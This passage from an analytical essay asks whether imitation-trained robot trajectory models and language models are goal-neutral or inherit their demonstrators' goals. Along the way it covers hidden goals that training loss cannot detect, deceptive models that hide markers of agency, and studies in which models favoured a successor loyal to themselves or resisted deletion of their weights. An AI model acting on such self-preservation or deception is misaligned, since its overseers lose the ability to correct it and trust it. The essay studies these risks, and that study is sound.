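A prompt usually reveals much more about the intended character than a robot's state reveals about the demonstrator's goal. Suppose 1 per cent of authors hold some unusual view, and a prompt contains ten words that are each twice as likely to come from them as from anyone else. If the words count as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability that the author holds the view rises to 91 per cent, so the prompt can select a rare character. If 1 per cent of demonstrators have an unusual destination, and the current state is twice as likely on the way there, the probability rises only to 2 per cent, and the model stays close to its average over all the demonstrators.

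This also weakens the comparison with physics. A real person's goals depend on how their brain is arranged, so the laws of physics don't need to contain any goals. A robot's recorded state contains joint angles and the positions of objects, but not the mind or controller that chose the actions. The model has to supply those choices, and any preference the demonstrators shared ends up in its weights. Janus warns that rules and configurations play different roles in language models than in real physics, so we can't assume that a language model's knowledge belongs only to its characters. That warning applies more strongly to a trajectory prior.

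The comparison weakens further when a robot executes what the model generates. In a story, a language model generates both the characters and their world. Diffuser similarly generates future states as well as actions, but once the robot executes an action, the real environment determines the next state, whatever the model predicted. Execution therefore removes the model's physics, the most plausibly neutral part of the prior. The real world takes the place of P in the formula for p(τ), so the model affects what happens only through the actions it chooses.

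According to Shanahan and colleagues, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing the part of someone who does "starts to look a little moot" when the actions have real effects. A person tricked into sending money loses it even if the system was only playing a role. Language models with access to email or bank accounts can cause such effects, so in this respect they differ from robots only in degree.

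### A neutral rule whose samples all have goals

The simulator view suggests a way to reconcile the neutrality and inheritance claims:

1. The training procedure favours no goal, because it would copy any demonstrators equally well.
2. Every demonstrator in the dataset was pursuing a goal.
3. An accurate sample behaves as some demonstrator might have behaved.
4. Therefore every sample pursues a goal, although the rule that generates the samples is neutral.

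A defender of the neutrality claim can accept all of this and reply that the sample is goal-directed but the model is not. Unguided behaviour would then be purposeful, but the model would not prefer one purpose over another.

The argument is weak because a neutral training procedure does not always produce a neutral model. A procedure that would copy any agent produces a biased model if all the agents it copies want the same thing.

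Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the dataset. If half the demonstrators in the corridor walked to each exit, the reply seems right, because each plan has a destination but the model favours neither exit, just as Andreas's network favoured neither set of beliefs. If all the demonstrators walked to the right-hand exit, the reply seems to fail, because every plan goes there and the model itself favours that exit. Attributing the goal only to the plans wouldn't change any prediction about where the next plan will go.

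A practical test is to keep the weights fixed and change only the context. If the model then pursues incompatible goals equally well, the context or the sampling noise is selecting the goal. Large language models often pass this test. OpenVLA-OFT mostly failed a version of it. When Fang and colleagues gave it new instructions in familiar scenes, it usually carried on with the old task. In that case, it makes more sense to attribute the preference for the old task to the model.

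Many priors fall between these extremes. If 80 per cent of demonstrators turned left at a junction, the tendency to turn left four times out of five is a property of the model, but the direction taken in any one plan is a property of that sample.

### Objections to the simulator view

The essay *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues for simply calling these models predictors. Its first objection is that "simulation" suggests a single world or person, whereas a prediction averages over many possible ones. Given the opening of a news story about the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub, one model assigned a probability of about 90 per cent to the text being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Its prediction could still have averaged over different possible writers and dates.

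In the comments, a supporter of the simulator view replied that they had always taken it to mean a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies information. The critic agreed with this reading and said the objection was mostly to the word "simulator". Another commenter defended the word because it separates the model from its characters, while "predictor" leads people to ask whether the model is an agent that wants to minimise its prediction error. For trajectory priors, the word matters little as long as nobody mistakes one sampled plan for the whole distribution.

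The other, more serious objection is that a model can predict very well and still generate badly. Suppose someone changes a good language model so that it always gives a 1 per cent probability to a special token that never occurs in the training text. Every real token keeps 99 per cent of its former probability, so the loss rises by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens has a 99.996 per cent chance of containing the special token. After that token, the model could write nonsense or pursue a goal that no author had without affecting its training loss, because no training text contains the token.

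This generalizes the compounding-error problem for cloned policies. The neutrality and inheritance claims both rely on the model reproducing the data, so neither is supported once the model has left familiar situations. The example shows only that a low prediction loss can't rule out hidden goals in such states, not that real models develop them. The critic points out that a perfect predictor wouldn't have this problem, but every useful model is imperfect.

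The simulator view can also be made to fit almost any behaviour. If a model lies to protect itself, we can say it has a goal, or that it is simulating a character with that goal. The second explanation includes the first and adds a layer of simulation. Marks and colleagues describe two positions in this dispute. In one, the language model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no purposes.

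Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing whether a model does more than predict people by comparing it with the people it is supposed to predict. They list markers of agency, such as seeking resources, resisting changes to one's goals and giving up a reward now for a larger one later. If a model shows these much more strongly than humans do, that is some evidence that it isn't merely predicting a human, although it could be predicting an unusually agentic character. They also warn that a deceptive model could hide the markers.

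The same comparison would work for an unguided trajectory model. Researchers could push the model and its demonstrators off course and compare how reliably each returns to the original goal. If the model did better than its demonstrators, that would need further explanation, which might be something ordinary, such as sampling at low temperature.

### Whether imitation passes on human goals

Bengio and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from the same facts. Humans have goals, so a model that imitates them is imitating agents. It may infer a goal from the kind of person speaking, even if the prompt never mentions that goal, and then write what someone pursuing it would write. They expect such models to absorb the full range of human goals, especially self-preservation and power-seeking, which help with almost any other aim.

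Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any goals, but they too expect a model to express a wish to survive if the prompt resembles a conversation between humans. They warn that a model playing such a role could do as much harm as a real human under severe threat. The two groups therefore disagree less about what an unguided model will do than about whether to call the goals the model's own.

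Shared goals are important in datasets with many demonstrators. The demonstrators' different final goals can cancel out in the average, but the intermediate goals they all share don't. For example, a copy of D4RL's driving controller would have no destination but would still avoid collisions. Similarly, human authors disagree about politics, but most want to stay alive. A model trained on a broad dataset may therefore be neutral about final goals but strongly inclined towards common intermediate ones.

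Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI, which would stay appropriately uncertain about how the world works, including what people intend. They also distinguish between predicting that someone would say a sentence and judging whether the sentence is true. The nearest equivalent for trajectories would be a model that learns the effects of actions without learning which actions the demonstrators chose. It would contain the dynamics P but not the policy π, so it would have no demonstrators' preferences to reproduce. It would also lose much of what makes Diffuser useful, since even an optimiser with a perfect model of the physics did far worse than Diffuser in the mazes.

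### What language models take from their training text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report the most direct experiment on inheritance in language models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the text said about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

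Before any training on instructions or human preferences, each model received a prompt describing it as an AI assistant and chose between two actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

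| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even in situations they didn't describe, while those about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect that didn't extend to other situations. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 don't show a preference for misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their two-option questions are simplistic and that they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs with different random seeds.

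The paper presents the results as a challenge to the assumption that pretraining produces a "relatively neutral substrate", whose values come mainly from later training. The results do count against neutrality in the models' default behaviour as assistants, because the prompt gave them a role without saying which action to take, and their choices depended on their training text. The simulator view can accommodate this, because that text may have changed what the models predict an AI assistant would do while leaving the tendencies of other characters as they were.

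*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that a model can acquire a preference even from text that contains no preferences or actions. The researchers trained versions of five models on statements about what the model is, such as its weights or a single running instance. The versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those weights, and those that identified with a running instance became 52 points more likely to protect the instance. In most of the other comparisons, models became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so the training didn't increase self-protection in general.

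Such results don't transfer directly to a trajectory prior. Language models can learn from a description how an AI is supposed to behave, without any examples of the behaviour. A dataset of joint angles and motor commands contains no descriptions, so a model trained only on it can inherit a goal only from what the demonstrators did. Vision-language-action models could take goals both from the demonstrators' movements and from what people have written about robots, because developers usually build them on models already trained on images and text.
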